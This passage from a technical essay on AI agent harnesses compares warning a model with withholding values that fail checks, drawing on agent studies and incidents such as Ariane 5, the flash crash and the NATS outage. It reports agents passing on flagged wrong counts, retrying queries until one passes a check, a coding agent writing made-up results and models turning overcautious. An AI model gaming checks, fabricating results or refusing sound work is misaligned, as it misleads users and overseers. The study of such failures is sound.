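| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 18 models, including o3, o4-mini and models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama and Ministral families |
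| Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Su and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, hy3, qwen3-vl-plus |
| Murshed | Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6 in the main tests |
| Singh and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Ultra |

Some of the failures will probably become rarer as models improve. In the appointment test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that the date had passed and then ignored that fact in 58 of 87 responses. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of its 84 responses. But a model that is better at its tasks isn't always more careful. In the fault tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but more than three times as many false ones.

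Other failures come from missing information. Claude Sonnet 5 answered only half of the questions correctly when a file changed after the model had read it, because nothing in its context showed the change. A stronger model might choose to read the file again before answering, and a trading agent could likewise check the price again before every order. But without a new read or a message from the harness, an agent can't tell whether a price has changed, however well it reasons.

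## Why the decision to stop belongs outside the model

When a tool result fails a check, the harness can pass the value to the model with a warning or withhold it. Suppose an agent asks for a share price and two sources disagree. If the harness passes the price with a warning, the model receives "$50, but this price failed a check" and decides whether to buy. If the harness withholds the price, the model receives only a message that no usable price is available.

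A warning preserves information that a capable model might use well. The model might know from an earlier step that one of the sources is often slow. But it could also buy at $50 despite the warning. The monitor in Kaynar and colleagues' fabrication study both advised the agent and rejected some final answers, so the results don't show how well advice works alone. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested the two approaches separately.

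### Wrong counts from working services

Their study is about counts, which agents often request from scientific databases through an API, the interface a service offers to other programs. If an agent misnames a filter, a well-designed API returns an error. Other APIs ignore the filter, count everything, and return the total with a success code.

In one study, researchers sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and ten ignored at least one misnamed filter. The worst case was ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Three APIs dropped a filter if its value contained a typo, and six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Eleven of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways. Because the researchers chose the mistakes, the study shows how APIs handle a bad request but not how often agents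 send one.

A wrong count looks like any other number, so the harness has to send further queries to expose it. Dip and colleagues use an identity that holds for any API that applies its filters correctly:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue lists 150 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. When an agent queries the number of tumour samples that passed, a working API returns 90. The harness then queries the number that did not pass (60) and the total number of tumour samples (150), and checks that the first two counts add up to the total. An API that ignores the quality filter returns 150 for both the passed and failed counts. These add up to 300 instead of 150, so the harness can detect that the count is wrong without having the right one.

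Prices have similar identities, though only approximate ones. The dollar price of cbETH divided by the dollar price of ether should be close to the amount of ether per cbETH, about 1.12. With Moonwell's false cbETH price of $1.12, that ratio would have been about 0.0006.

The count identity misses consistent errors. If an API also counts "tumour-adjacent" samples as tumours, all its counts are wrong but still add up. The identity can also fail when the API is working correctly, for instance if some samples have no quality result and so appear in neither group.

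### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard around this check. They gave agents 36 tasks, in each of which the agent had to count how many of 400 records met two or three conditions, and injected six kinds of fault into the API. A fault lasted for the whole run, so asking again produced the same wrong count. The table gives averages for seven open models.

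| What the harness did when the check failed | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent, which could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone barely helped, although the agents took some notice of it. Their stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40 percent of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They reported the number anyway, apparently because the task asked for one.

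Explicit permission to give no number made a large difference, but the effect varied between models. With the same warning and permission, one model gave no wrong answers, while another gave wrong answers in 59 percent of runs. A developer who relies on this approach has to retest it whenever the model changes.

Permission to abstain was not enough without evidence that something was wrong. Agents that were allowed to abstain and warned in general terms about unreliable tools, but given no check, still gave wrong answers in 73.3 percent of runs. To separate the effect of evidence from that of enforcement, the researchers had another model judge each result. In some runs the judge saw only the API's reply, and in others it also saw the results of the extra queries. Either the agent received the verdict as advice, or the harness enforced it by blocking results the judge rejected.

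| Wrong answers with a fault | Judge advises the agent | Harness blocks what the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge also sees the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking didn't help when the judge couldn't tell which counts were wrong. Giving the judge good evidence didn't help either when the agent was free to ignore its flags, and the agent reported the flagged count in 77.4 percent of the runs that the better-informed judge flagged.

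SilentGuard doesn't need a judge. If a count fails the check, the harness repeats the request once. If the count fails again, the harness removes it from the reply and tells the agent not to guess. The harness accepts only a count that has passed the check as the agent's final answer. After rejecting two answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

Removing the failed count mattered as well as checking the answer. In a variant where the harness accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible, wrong answers rose to an average of 8.8 percent, and to 24.8 percent for one model. In about half of these cases, the agent kept sending different queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's result instead of answering the original question.

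The researchers later tested three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. On average, these gave wrong answers in 70.2 percent of faulty runs without a check and in 0.5 percent with SilentGuard. Most of these runs took place on the internal platform of the biotechnology company Genentech, which doesn't allow the release of the logs, so outsiders can't inspect them.

### What withholding costs

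SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. In runs with a fault, the seven open models answered correctly 2.4 percent of the time with SilentGuard and 16.4 percent of the time without a check. The overall effect depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of tasks have one, agents with SilentGuard answer 67 percent of all tasks, and 3.3 percent of those answers are wrong. Without a check, they answer 90 percent of tasks, and 24.6 percent of those answers are wrong. Out of 100 tasks, that is about 65 correct and 2 wrong answers with SilentGuard, and 68 correct and 22 wrong answers without it. Losing about three correct answers to avoid twenty wrong ones is worthwhile unless wrong answers are nearly harmless.

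The results were weaker for six new faults that the researchers wrote after finishing the design. In tests without a model, the harness reduced wrong counts from 61.1 to 24.5 percent. All the remaining errors came from faults that the check could not detect.

Dip and colleagues also tried a harness that repaired a failed count by calculating it another way. On the original faults, it raised the share of correct answers to 57.3 percent. On the new faults, it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified. This is worse than an ordinary silent fallback, because the mark gives the user a reason to trust the substitute.

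A plain retry handles brief faults better than SilentGuard. On public benchmark tasks where a fault affected only the first call to a tool, agents completed 60.4 percent when the harness sent every call twice, compared with 47.6 percent with SilentGuard. But sending every call twice also repeated bookings, payments and messages about 2.4 times per run, compared with 0.2 for SilentGuard.

When a result is withheld, an agent can sometimes correct its request instead of abstaining. The researchers also gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. The harness could check each request against the API's published list of parameters and reject it before it ran. Correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent, because an agent that knew which name was wrong could usually rewrite the request. This check alone accounted for almost all of the improvement, and it uses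 far fewer resources than the extra queries.

### Trading agents with no limit outside the model

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents based on language models. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration, so a price with a maximum age of three minutes would expire before the agent reached a decision.

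Seven of the designs have public code, which Wang and Saxena audited using a language model, a pattern search and their own reading of disputed passages. None of the seven has code outside the model that enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a loss limit. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. QuantAgent's public code lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

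None of the seven research prototypes can send an order to a broker, so the missing limits do no harm until someone connects the code to a real account. Whoever does that has to add the limits. The review covers only what the papers describe, so a company running one of these designs may have controls that no paper mentions.

To estimate what the missing controls cost, the researchers recorded how three models traded in 108 market situations. They then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that bought and sold with the same frequencies, each deciding once every 240 seconds. They tested three controls that don't depend on the model:

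- An automatic halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
- Hard limits cap each agent's position and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 percent, according to the broker's prices.
- A second-source rule prevents agents from acting on a headline that no other source confirms.

The table shows the average size of the largest price fall, with 400 agents that traded like the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

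| | After a false headline | After a large sale by an outside trader |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The second-source rule works perfectly against the false headline but does nothing about the outside sale, because that price fall is real. The halt and the limits help in both cases because they respond to prices and positions, regardless of what the model has read. When the agents made faster decisions, every 60 seconds, the fall after the outside sale grew to 35.9 percent, but with the halt and hard limits it stayed at 9.2 percent.

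The hard limits stop an agent from trading without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with a stop-loss that sold at the same 3 percent threshold, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first sales pushed the price past other agents' triggers, and their sales set off more. A stop-loss is reasonable for one small account in a large market, but a developer who supplies the same agent to thousands of customers should be wary of giving them all the same trigger.

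The automatic halt also stopped trading when nothing was wrong. DeepSeek agents triggered it 0.6 times in an average calm hour and Gemini agents 2.4 times, because their own trades moved the price. A less sensitive setting reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5. The simulation also favors halting in one respect. Its other traders always buy when the price falls below the asset's true value, so an agent that stops trading can count on the price recovering from any unjustified fall.

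### How frameworks report errors

When a tool call fails, most software for building agents reports the failure to the model and lets the model decide what to do next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes the main arrangements. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, a failed result carries a flag named `isError`, which the agent's software should pass on to the model. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, uses a function that the developer can replace to turn a tool's error into a message to the model. Google's equivalent can retry a failed tool up to three times, giving the model guidance on what to change.

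The flag helps only with errors that the tool recognizes. When an API ignores a filter and reports success, nothing sets the flag. A developer can make a replaceable error function return a clear refusal, but could just as easily make it return the last known price, which would be a silent fallback.

Even when the error is explicit, its position in the conversation affects what the agent does. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models on three kinds of error. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct the input when the error named a wrong one, and stop and tell the user when access was refused.

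In the first experiment, the error appeared in the tool's reply, where agent software normally puts it. After a temporary fault, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. The researchers then removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note in the user's message. The same five models responded correctly to temporary faults and wrong inputs almost every time.

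The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a different problem. With the failed call removed, it kept calling the tool after being refused access. Adding "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 cases, but a new user message after the failed exchange stopped it in 59 of 60. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly 95 percent of the time with the ordinary error, 2 percent with the failed call removed, and 100 percent when the failed call stayed and a new message followed it.

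Woo and colleagues built this last arrangement into the software that runs the models and tested it with a coding agent. In 12 runs, the agent needed data from a service that refused access. With the new message, it reported the problem every time. Without the message, it reported the problem in 7 runs and wrote a file of made-up results in 5. The test was small and used only one agent, and the same arrangement made no measurable difference on the tasks from Kraishan's study.

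Better messages help an agent recover or explain what went wrong, but they are a poor way to guarantee that it stops. A developer might change a message's layout for unrelated reasons, and that change can take a model from almost always stopping to almost never stopping.

### When an order may already have gone through

After a temporary fault, Woo and colleagues add a message telling the model that repeating the call should succeed, but they warn against using it for calls that change something. A program can safely repeat a price request. But if an agent orders 20 shares and the connection times out, the order may never have arrived, or the exchange may have filled it and the confirmation may have been lost. If the agent resends the order, it may end up with 40 shares.

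Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose a layer of code that checks before it retries. After an unclear result, it looks for the intended effect, such as an order for 20 shares in the account, and reaches one of three findings:

- The effect is there, so the code reports success and sends nothing.
- The effect is missing, so the code sends the request again.
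- The code can't tell, so it waits and checks again, and reports failure if it runs out of attempts.

Each request also includes an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the code retries the request. A server that supports such keys detects the retry and doesn't carry out the request twice.

The study tested this on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice, with faults such as timeouts and half-finished updates. At the highest fault rate, an agent that simply retried produced duplicates in 72 percent of runs on one task and 76 percent on the other. With the checking code, both figures fell to 20 percent. The study used one model and only 25 runs per result, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

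In a separate test on the first task, Mansoor and colleagues also tried code that checked but never retried. It produced duplicates in about 20 percent of runs, compared with 28 percent for checking and retrying and 42 percent for retrying without checking. It also completed slightly more tasks than the version that checked and retried. The differences between the two checking versions are small, but they suggest that most of the reduction in duplicates comes from the check, and that an agent loses little by stopping after it.

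Some duplicates probably remain because the check can also return stale data. If the exchange takes a few seconds to list new orders, a check after one second finds nothing and the code orders again. The trading program described earlier can avoid this because its orders expire after 30 seconds. If it waits until the order has expired and the exchange's list has had time to update, a missing order can no longer turn up late. The program can then read a new price and decide again whether to buy.

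Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's name, the action, its details and the approximate time. Two deliberate purchases of 20 shares within the same period would get the same key, so the server would ignore the second. It is safer to create a random key each time the agent decides to place an order, save it to disk, and reuse it for every attempt at that order.

### Would a stronger model need the block?

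The best evidence for leaving the decision to the model comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. In Dip and colleagues' tests, a warning cut its wrong answers from 89.4 to 11.3 percent, and permission to abstain reduced them further to 2.3 percent. If future models all respond like this, a warning might be enough for many purposes.

Advice also works better when the tool's reply shows that something is wrong. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of IBM add-ons for agents. One of them asks a model to review each tool result for failures returned with a success code, such as a reply that reads "Service under maintenance", and can pass the verdict to the agent. On a test of database questions, this nearly doubled one measure of how many questions the agent fully or partly answered. The reviewing model could detect those failures from the text, but a count alone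 doesn't show that an API ignored a filter.

There are three reasons against relying on Sol's judgement. First, its sister models did much worse with the same warning and permission, giving wrong answers in 35.9 percent (Terra) and 45.1 percent (Luna) of faulty runs. Companies often switch to a cheaper model, and they may lose a safeguard that depends on the model when they do. Second, Sol still needed the harness to run the check, since without a check it had the highest error rate of the three. Third, the warning made Sol overcautious. On tasks without a fault, its correct answers fell from 98.6 percent to 77.8 percent with a warning and to 86.1 percent with permission added. With SilentGuard, it answered all of these tasks correctly.

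The models became even more cautious when asked to run the check themselves. The three GPT-5.6 models then gave few wrong answers, 4.5 percent on average, but they answered only 20.4 percent of the fault-free tasks correctly, apparently because they mostly declined to answer.

### Blocking the order and keeping the data

A more serious objection to hard blocks is that they discard usable data. SilentGuard withholds a value only when it fails an exact check such as the count identity. Rules learned from past replies can be wrong, so when a value breaks one, SilentGuard shows it with a warning. Most price checks can also be wrong, since a real crash fails a rate-of-change check and a four-minute-old price is often still accurate.

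The harness can reduce this cost by blocking the order while leaving the doubtful price available for other uses, such as a market summary that states the price's age. When the agent wants to buy, it calls an order tool that accepts an asset and a budget but no price. The tool reads the price itself:

```
function buy(asset, budget):            # the model supplies only these
    if agent_state != NORMAL:
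        return "Trading is halted. No order placed."

    p = checked_read(asset, limits, last_good)
    if p is NoPrice:
        alert_owner(p.reason)
        return "No usable price: " + p.reason + ". No order placed."

    last_good = p
    budget   = min(budget, limits.max_budget)
    quantity = min(budget / p.value, limits.max_quantity)
    key      = new_random_key()
    save(key, asset, quantity)          # before sending
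    return send_and_verify(key, asset, quantity,
                           max_price = p.value * 1.005,
                           expires   = 30 s)
```

Here `send_and_verify` sends the order and, after a timeout, looks for the order before doing anything else. The model can still decide badly whether to buy, perhaps because it read a doubtful price, but it can't use that price to size the order or set its limit. The owner can change the limits or clear a halt, but the model has no tool for either. This avoids the weakness of Citigroup's pop-up, which the person who made the mistake could dismiss.

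The model should still be able to stop on its own. It may detect a problem that no check covers, such as news that a company's shares are about to split, and it can decline to buy without approval from the harness. If the model is too cautious, the owner misses some trades and can see why.

None of this works if the agent can trade without calling `buy`. An agent that can run its own programs and read the password for the exchange account can place orders that way. Two of the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena audited run model-written code on the operator's computer with no isolation. The harness should therefore keep the password where the model's programs can't reach it, and the exchange account should have its own limits on order size where the exchange offers them.

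## When halting does more harm than acting

Under the rule given earlier, an agent should act on a doubtful price only if the chance of a bad price is below (G + H) / (G + L). With a gain (G) of $200 from a good trade, a loss (L) of $50,000 from a bad one and no cost of halting (H), that limit was 0.4 percent. But suppose the order would offset a losing position. If leaving the position uncovered costs another $20,000 on average, the limit rises to 20,200 / 50,200, or 40 percent. The agent should then place the order even if the price has a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

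H is harder to estimate than G or L because it depends on how long the halt lasts and how many other systems halt at the same time, and the agent usually can't observe either. Leaving H out of the design in effect sets it to zero, so the agent will stop too often.

### A rocket with no safe state

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It had two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one active and one running as a backup. Each measured the rocket's orientation and movement, and the main computer steered by the active unit's measurements. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry, reconstructs what happened:

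1. Both units tried to convert a number to a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, the rocket that the software came from.
2. The conversion failed, and the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same within a fraction of a second.
3. The active unit sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern, and the main computer interpreted it as flight data.
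4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered sideways, the air tore off its boosters, and it destroyed itself as designed.

The number that caused the failure was no longer needed. It came from a routine that aligns the unit before lift-off, which kept running during the flight only because Ariane 4 had needed it to restart a countdown quickly. The specification nevertheless required a unit to shut down after any software error. Its designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, where shutting down is sensible because a healthy backup takes over. A backup running the same software offers no protection against a software error. The unit also could not restart, because recalculating the rocket's orientation in flight is too difficult.

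A rocket without guidance is lost, so H was about as large as L, and under the rule almost any estimate of the rocket's orientation was worth using. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for every sensor to keep sending best-effort data, and for errors to be confined, where possible, to the task in which they occur. The second measure would have been enough for Ariane, since a unit could have dropped the alignment routine and kept measuring. The first is riskier to apply generally. The faulty unit on Qantas flight 72 kept sending data, and some of it put the aircraft into a dive.

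Ariane also shows how a refusal can go wrong. The diagnostic pattern accurately reported a failure, but the main computer read it as a measurement, much as Palmy's code read a zero as a price. Best-effort data must therefore be labeled, like any other substitute, and a failure report must not be readable as a number.

### When the buyers all leave

Even a system with a good safe state can do harm if it halts at the same time as many others. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes two separate shortages of buyers.

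At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a large trader began using a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling speed to the volume of trading, without regard to price. Thirteen minutes later, with the price falling fast, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in these futures for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.

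The second shortage was in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused after unusually large price moves. Pausing limits losses and also serves as a data-integrity check, since it gives someone time to find out whether a sudden fall is real or comes from a faulty feed. Many of the programs paused at about the same time. Some firms came back with smaller or less attractive offers, and others withdrew completely. Sell orders kept arriving, and some met only placeholder offers to buy, as low as one cent, which nobody had expected to trade. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their level a few minutes earlier.

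Each firm may have applied the decision rule correctly for itself. It lost little by pausing, so its own H was small, and the sellers bore most of the harm. Wang and Saxena's simulation of trading agents couldn't show this effect because its other traders always bought when the price fell too low, whereas in May 2010 traders of that kind left the market.

The futures pause worked better because it stopped sellers as well as buyers. When an agent withdraws alone, its offers to buy disappear while everyone else's sell orders remain.

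One possible remedy is to stagger the thresholds so that programs don't all stop at the same price. Suppose an outside sale lowers the price by 5 percent, and the withdrawal of every agent would lower it by another 3.5 points. If all the agents halt at 5 percent, they all leave and the total fall is 8.5 percent. If their thresholds range evenly from 3 to 10 percent, the early halts deepen the fall and trigger some of the others, until:

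fall = 5 + 3.5 × (fall − 3) / 7

The fall stops at 7 percent, when 57 percent of the agents have halted and the rest are still trading. This improvement depends on the agents being a modest part of the market. If their withdrawal would lower the price by 10 points instead of 3.5, each point of decline triggers enough halts to cause more than another point, and the fall continues until every agent has halted. Staggering also needs someone to coordinate it. A developer can vary the thresholds among thousands of customers who run the same agent, but competing firms can't easily coordinate theirs.

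### Cars waiting for an answer

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis froze mid-ride. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had planned for this kind of missing data, and its cars treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before crossing, and that Saturday many cars did so at once. This created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

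A small increase in demand can cause a large backlog. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting and the next one has to wait five minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented because Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how long the cars waited.

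Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, had called for years for a stricter definition of the state that a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he cites the jams as an example of why this is needed, since a car stopped in a live traffic lane is not in a safe state. He also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam requires moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent. Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their connection, that they might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have had no good way to manage more requests than its staff could answer. Waymo's account supports the third explanation.

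Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended the service, and Mission Local (2025) reports that the cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon. During the suspension, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A parked car is safe, unlike one waiting at a junction, but the car needs a few more reads and decisions before it can park. Agents in other systems may also need to act before they can stop safely, for example by making one more trade.

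Waymo's main technical change is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This second source of information explains why the signals appear dark to the cameras. One dark signal could mean that a camera has failed, but that is an unlikely explanation for hundreds of dark signals in a district with no electricity.

An agent that asks its owner before each doubtful trade can end up waiting in a queue if a single support team answers for a thousand agents. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the agent does if nobody replies in time.

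### One flight plan stops a national service

A check does more harm than necessary if one failed item stops the processing of all the others. This happened in Britain's air traffic control system on 28 August 2023. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel for the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, traces the failure to a single valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

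The software had to find the point at which the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected the two nearest points because they were missing from the airline's original plan, and tried the next one, Deauville in France, whose code was DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it. It raised an error and disconnected itself so that corrupt data wouldn't reach the controllers. The backup, which ran the same software, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

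The halt succeeded in one respect, since the panel found no reports of safety incidents as a direct result. But staff could manually enter only about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy period. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, many for several days, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

The halt lasted for hours partly because the plan stayed at the front of a queue. Whenever engineers reconnected the system, the queue sent it the same plan, and the system shut down again. The duty engineer who knew the system best was on call at home because it was a public holiday, and took an hour and a half to reach the site. More than four hours passed before anyone contacted the manufacturer, whose engineers estimate that they took less than 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to move the plan out of the queue.

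NERL, the company that runs the system, defended halting on the grounds that the software couldn't tell whether the fault affected one plan or many, so it was safest to stop and call an engineer. That is a reasonable argument after a single error, but the software could have checked by setting the plan aside and trying the next ones. If a hundred had passed, the fault would almost certainly have been confined to the first plan, and the system could still have halted if several more had failed. The software had already processed more than 15 million plans successfully, so one failure was weak evidence of a general fault.

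The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had another reason for not setting plans aside. Later messages can amend earlier ones, so losing one may corrupt those that follow. A quarantine would therefore have to hold every message about the affected flight until someone had entered the plan by hand. Staff already did this for the few plans the software rejected in normal operation. NERL told the panel that it wasn't possible here because the error prevented the software from removing the plan from the queue. That was true of the software as built, but a different design could have avoided the problem. The manufacturer also agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had just stopped the main system.

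The narrower design is common in other software. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, part of Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, recommends that a program processing a batch of items continue when one fails. The program puts the failed item and the reason it failed in a separate queue for someone to look at later.

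### Failing open at Google and Cloudflare

Two large internet outages in 2025 had a similar cause, and both operators decided afterwards that some of their systems should fail open.

On 12 June 2025, a policy update with blank fields reached Service Control, the system that checks requests to Google's cloud services against customers' permissions and quotas. New code couldn't handle the blanks, and because the update had spread to every region within seconds, Service Control crashed worldwide. In its incident report, Google promised to separate the parts of Service Control and make them fail open, so that requests still go through when a check fails.

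Separating the quota check from the permission check matters as much as letting the quota check fail open. When the quota check fails open, some customers exceed their allowance for a few hours, but a permission check that failed open could let strangers read customers' data. A component that runs both checks and handles all errors the same way will therefore handle errors in one of them incorrectly.

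On 18 November 2025, visitors to many websites got an error page because Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, couldn't tell whether they were bots. Cloudflare scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot, using software that loads a regularly updated file. After a database change, the file doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit, which the software treated as a fatal error. Engineers ended the main disruption by restoring an earlier version of the file.

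After a second outage in December, Cloudflare said it would replace such hard failures throughout its critical systems. If a configuration file is corrupt or out of range, the software will log the error and either return to a known good state or let traffic through without scoring it. Some services may let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

The November outage shows the danger of failing open with a silent fallback value. Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but silently gave every visitor a score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore also blocked people. If the software had omitted the score and flagged it as missing, each customer's rules could have dealt with the gap.

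Going back to the last good configuration is safer than going back to the last good price, because configuration goes out of date more slowly. Yesterday's bot-detection file is nearly as good as today's, but yesterday's price can easily be several percent wrong. A trading agent's order limits are also configuration, so if the agent can't load a new limits file, it should keep the old limits, which are usually close to the new ones and much safer than none.

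### Expired addresses that still work

The domain name system (DNS) translates a website's name into the numerical address of a server. DNS servers keep copies of recent answers, and the website's owner sets how long a copy may be used. RFC 8767, an internet standard published in 2020, allows a DNS server to use an expired copy if it tries to get a new one and fails. It suggests a limit of one to three days past expiry. The server should give the old answer a lifetime of only 30 seconds so that the user's computer soon asks again.

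This is sensible under the decision rule. Most websites keep the same address for months, so q is small. If the address has changed, the user usually can't reach the site, but they couldn't have reached it without an address either. L is therefore about equal to H, the limit is close to 100 percent, and an expired address is nearly always better than none.

The argument for using expired addresses fails if a wrong address can lead the user to an impostor. On secure websites, the browser checks the site's certificate before it sends anything private, and a server that has taken over an old address normally won't have a valid one. Most browsers aren't told that an address has expired, but this later check makes the fallback tolerable. RFC 8767 also acknowledges that attackers might disable a site's official DNS servers to keep an old record in use longer.

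The AWS guidance also advises programs to continue their main function when something they depend on fails, using slightly stale data, alternative data or none. For example, an online shop that can't load its personal recommendations should still display the rest of the page. The guidance lists deleting stored data because a refresh failed as a common mistake. For payments, it suggests that consistent records may matter more than staying available.

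The same guidance says engineers should generally avoid fallbacks, and refers them to Gabrielson's article. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the program normally works from a stored copy and only the updates have stopped. The program then keeps doing what it did before, so it runs no rarely used code and puts no sudden load on another server.

### Inaction by a lender

A lender that stops liquidating when its price feed fails is choosing to keep all of its loans open while the market moves. Suppose it has lent $75 million against collateral worth $100 million. The collateral still covers the loans if it falls by 20 percent, but if it falls by 40 percent, the lender is short by $15 million.

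The harm from a halt therefore starts near zero and then rises quickly. The table shows this for a turbulent market with annual volatility of 200 percent, using the random-walk model from earlier and assuming that nobody repays or adds collateral during the halt.

| Length of halt | Typical price change | Chance that the collateral no longer covers the loans | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
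| One hour | 2.1% | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| One day | 10.5% | 0.8% | $30,000 |
| One week | 27.7% | 18% | $2.8 million |

A week-long halt costs more than 90 times as much as a day-long one. Real prices jump, so the figures for the shorter halts are too low, but the pattern is still a strong reason to give such a halt a deadline. A lender that can replace a broken feed within hours can tolerate a pause in liquidations while the price is doubtful, but one that needs a week, as Compound did for its ether market in 2022, should have a second feed ready.

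Borrowers also behave differently during a halt. A borrower whose collateral is losing value can wait to see whether the price recovers, keeping the collateral if it does and walking away with the loan if it doesn't.

This gives some borrowers a reason to cause the halt. Suppose a borrower is about to lose $50,000 in a liquidation and can block the lender's price feed for $10,000, perhaps by flooding a server with requests. If the lender stops liquidating whenever the feed stops, the borrower can delay the liquidation for a fifth of what it would cost them. The borrower only has to keep prices from arriving, which is usually much easier than forging one.

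Adding a second source makes this attack easier if the lender requires both, because the attacker can silence either one. Requiring both also causes more accidental halts. If each source is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the other, the lender halts about 2 percent of the time, or about seven days a year. If the lender has three such sources and needs any two, it halts about 0.03 percent of the time, or less than three hours a year, and an attacker has to silence two sources at once.

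That calculation is reliable only if the feeds fail independently, which is difficult to confirm from outside. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, some of Cloudflare's services failed too because they relied on it. Price feeds from three different companies could all run on the same cloud service, and on a blockchain they all depend on the same network to deliver their updates. Congestion during a market crash can delay all three just when the lender needs them.

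The lender can also make the halt less valuable to an attacker. During the halt, it could keep liquidating any loan that would be in default at every plausible price, given the last good price and the time since then. The halt would then protect borrowers whose position is uncertain, but not those far past the limit.

### Reducing the size instead of stopping

An agent that can't decide between a full order and no order could place a small one. Whether this helps depends on how the harm from halting changes with the size of the order. Take the $20,000 example again, but with a 50 percent chance that the price is bad, which is above the limit of 40 percent:

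- A full order loses $24,900 on average (half of $50,000, minus half of $200).
- No order loses $20,000.
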